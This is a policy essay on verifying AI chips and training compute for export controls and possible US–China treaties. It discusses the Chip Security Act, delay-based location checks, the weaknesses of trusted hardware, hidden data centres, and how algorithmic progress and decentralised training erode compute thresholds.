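The US Congress is considering a limited form of chip-level verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips under export control. There is now little dispute that chips are being smuggled. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports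 that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The act concerns where chips are and would not reveal what they compute. It is also one-sided, because Washington would check foreign buyers but they would gain no right to check American chips. The treaty schemes from RAND and Oxford instead rely on hardware that both sides can examine.

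The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill does not require a specific technology and that periodic audits would suit sites without an internet connection.

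To check a chip's location, a server in a known place can send it a challenge and measure how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore unless someone had copied its signing key or otherwise compromised its security.

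Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country but not a building, which makes the check less useful to investigators but also less intrusive. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft it examined did not specify how to verify location if someone had compromised the secure part of the chip, or what penalty an owner would face for faking the signals.

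Nvidia's 2025 statement compared such mandates to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and for which it would have held keys to decrypt private calls. Researchers found flaws, the public distrusted it, and the government eventually gave it up. The comparison fits location checks poorly, because timing a chip's reply gives nobody access to the data on it. It fits off-switches better, because they would also depend on a small set of official keys that everyone had to trust.

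Foreign distrust is a more practical problem. In March 2024, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argued that controls built into hardware would make American chipmakers lose sales and the confidence of foreign customers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The episode shows that a proposal can cause suspicion before any law requires the feature. It is weaker evidence that such proposals reduce sales, because Beijing was already steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

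*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, makes the same argument about "global trust". It also reports that GeoComply, a location-verification company, signed a letter supporting the bill, so both sides have money at stake. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) replies that the United States currently has no idea where its most important chips go, and that researchers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s.

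The association also called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account that November. According to Newsroom America's report on the interview, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

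Nvidia's actions make his account more believable. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses signal delay and server data to assess whether they are where they should be, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The decision weakens the claim that tracking is not feasible, but a tool for cooperative customers does not show that tracking would catch a skilled smuggler.

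By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, had signed off the day before. The leaders had not yet released the text of the package.

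It is fair to ask the bill's sponsors whether location checks would lead to remote shutdown. CSIS notes that the draft postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a review. Reuters reported that Foster's first plan combined tracking with a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before each chip could connect. Congress would have to pass that bill separately, but critics who expect verification to grow into enforcement can cite a sponsor's stated plan.

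## Whether chip-level verification would hold against a determined state

Verification of an AI treaty would have to withstand a government that owns the chips, controls the building and can give orders to everyone who works there, whereas a location check under the Chip Security Act has to withstand smugglers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable in the treaty setting, because the chips' users could be the attackers and secret evasion could bring large economic or military advantages.

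### What special hardware adds

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry, cautioned against too much enthusiasm for hardware mechanisms in a blog post that year, *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. He wanted policymakers to start from the threat, work out how much assurance they need against it, and only then choose a mechanism, which may be software.

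A regulator checking whether domestic companies report their large training runs could use the data on chip-hours, power and network use that cloud providers already record for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Such software may be enough for a regulator who can also fine the company and question its staff.

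Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a delay-based system for tracking the location of exported chips would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system could run as software on chips like the H100, which already have secure areas for signing replies.

The case for new hardware is strongest when the state being inspected is a rival. An inspector who distrusts the operator and is not allowed to see the model needs something inside the data centre that the operator cannot fake. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, gives the example of a chip that attests that a model has passed an evaluation and reveals nothing else. Ordinary software cannot offer this assurance because the operator controls it.

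Existing hardware is weakest against physical attack. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect cloud customers from one another and from the cloud provider's staff, and RAND found that they do not protect the chip from physical attack. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would reduce the need for new chips, but not for trusted hardware. A useful experiment would have the same attackers try to break one rule enforced by software, then by a separate device, then by the chip itself. How much harder the chip was to defeat would show what the hardware adds.

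### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some received more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a secure version is not.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud usage records; rough power monitoring; physical inspection |
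| Near-term | Engineers could build it without basic research | Chip registry; location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; proof of training; attestation that resists a state; off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits built into chips |

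Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Domestic regulators can manage with the mechanisms in the first two rows, while a treaty would rely heavily on those in the third. However, Ansari also considers physical inspection, power monitoring and chip registries well suited to treaties, and those are ready or nearly so. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

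The schedule for on-chip verification is tight. Aarne and colleagues at CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If serious work began in January 2027, the hardware would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari suggests that governments could lose the leverage to require such features by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically), as chipmaking spreads and training needs fewer chips. These dates are rough, but they help explain why RAND and Oxford prefer separate devices.

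A state's specialist laboratories can open and alter individual chips, but Ansari thinks altering thousands one by one is economically implausible. The more serious danger is a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector could later find. This suits Shavit's random sampling, because an inspector would need to find only one altered chip.

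Sampling does not help if every chip left the factory with the same flaw. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. (She wrote the essay during a MIRI fellowship, and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's view.) A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the isolated area of a chip on which confidential computing depends. Its attestations can be trusted only if the keys that sign them can be, and the manufacturer puts those keys on the chip. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's certifying keys could, in principle, produce a valid report about work that no chip did. In a treaty between the United States and China, the manufacturer would probably be based in one of the two countries.

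Both sides can study open designs for security circuits, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but outsiders still cannot easily confirm that a factory followed them.

Gloria Z also points out that an attestation describes one program and does not prove that nothing else ran on the machine. She calculates that if 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre went unaccounted for, the missing capacity could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. This assumes the chips run at full speed, and at 30% utilisation they would need just over a year. Even so, an error of 1% could matter, because MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations.

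She is optimistic overall because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this technology to keep users' AI requests private, which gives them a commercial reason to fix many of its faults. But she admits that a company gains little by defending its product against the most extreme adversaries. Better evidence would come from giving skilled attackers the chips, a laboratory and several months, and publishing what they broke. The problem of keys is more political, and would be less severe if engineers from both countries approved the same open design and watched the same factory make it.

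### Chips that inspectors do not know about

Even chips that report accurately can cover only the data centres that are part of the verification system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. They asked how each would prevent prohibited use of monitored chips, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing undeclared chips. The proposals concentrate on monitored chips. As compute thresholds fall, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

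A lower threshold makes little difference to an inspector who already monitors every known chip, but it makes searching for violations much harder, because smaller sites can then break the rule and there are many more of them. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source project, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the project did not test deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they would not rule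 out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Ownership records help to narrow the search. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a hundred times as many as a 10-megawatt site holds, so records alone provide only a loose limit on what a state could hide. They would also miss chips that China made and did not report.

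Satellites could do much of the verification under the loosest proposed limit on training, but very little under the strictest. Four of the eight proposals set such a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in about four days and 10^25 in 39 days, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^27.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that monitoring at known sites succeeds, with a complete shutdown as the last resort, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other. Inspectors in a rival's territory might have no power to shut anything down. Since RAND doubts that today's chips could resist a state, known sites may be the weaker point at first, but hidden sites may become the weaker point as thresholds fall. A friendly country could help measure part of the problem cheaply by giving researchers a few months to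 find its data centres without a list, then publishing how many they missed at each size.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

A treaty that limits training compute assumes that compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker challenged that assumption in 2024. Ansari quotes her as saying that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which in her view makes fixed thresholds shortsighted.

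Some of the uncertainty comes from what happens after the main training run. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. A model can also do better by working on a problem for longer, which a cap on training does not limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much compute AI agents may use during a test changes how hard a task they can solve.

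Better algorithms are the larger problem. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same level of ability a year later with a sixth of the compute. Take 10,000 H100s at 30% utilisation and a capability that now needs 10^26 operations:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.30 ≈ 3.0 × 10^18 operations per second

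10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^18) ≈ 3.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 390 days.

After a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same capability needs about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which takes 65 days instead of 390. A developer willing to wait the full 390 days would need only about 1,700 chips. They would draw roughly 1.7 megawatts, far less than a site that satellites can reliably detect.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that the threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*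 (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, even though it believes that its efficient training would bring more of its own models under the rule.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor backslashN (2026) called the news "really bad" for treaties that rely on compute verification, worrying that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they are not already. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim was about "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that this year's better methods would cut that by a factor of three. On those figures, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and a stronger model would take more.

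Nesov's figures are guesses, but many supporters of compute governance make the same general reply, that the most capable systems will still need the most compute. Developers' spending supports this. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. The leading developers benefit from better algorithms as well as larger clusters, so a group with a fixed number of chips falls further behind them.

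Inspectors could still monitor an agreement about the frontier, such as one that requires safety tests for each year's most powerful models, because watching the largest clusters would show them most of what they needed to see. Keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach would be much harder, since a group that is falling behind can still reach this year's frontier a few years late. The treaty would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improved, which would make hidden sites harder to find.

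Governments could instead limit what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so Kaplan thinks a limit based on loss would need other measures too. An inspector would also have to test the model itself, which makes confidential computing more useful and a simple count of operations less useful.

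Much of this argument rests on guesswork because developers rarely publish their training compute. If they gave a regulator the figure for each new model, independent testers could compare it with the model's abilities and see how quickly any threshold was going out of date.

Decentralised training could undermine another assumption, that developers must gather their chips in one place. Newer training methods let chips exchange data much less often, and Ansari cites research that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of a hundred. Start-ups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections.

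That is still far from the frontier. One of those models, INTELLECT-1, was trained on about a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of 10^26. The model dates from 2024 and the methods have been improving, so it is a poor guide to how large decentralised runs can get. Ansari thinks that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if decentralised training keeps scaling up.

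Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without controlling all of it. That seems too strong for now, because training spread over many sites still needs large numbers of AI chips, and a registry could track those wherever they were. Distributed training most threatens the mechanisms that rely on detecting large buildings or limiting how chips connect, including RAND's fixed set.

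### Trying it out

Arms control offers a precedent for settling such technical disputes by experiment. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to bury a sensing cable near the bomb, while the Soviets preferred seismic readings from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

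The AI trials so far are much more modest. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined involved only willing partners. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, reports that engineers demonstrated an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024, but that no flexHEG projects were active when the essay appeared. Nvidia's location software runs at scale, but the company wrote it for its own chips.

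*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls as a testing ground, because checks on exported chips would be useful immediately and could later support a wider agreement. Smugglers would test the technology more realistically than willing partners do. But export checks, like the Chip Security Act, are one-sided and seldom concern what a chip has computed.

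A closer equivalent of the 1988 experiment would put each side's devices in a data centre on the other's territory. The hosts would declare what work they were running but secretly depart from the declaration on some days, and the visitors would have to identify those days. Neither government would need to expose a valuable model, because the hosts could train one that was already public. Even a small trial would produce error rates for compute accounting. It would also show whether engineers from both countries could agree on a device that each would allow in its own data centres.
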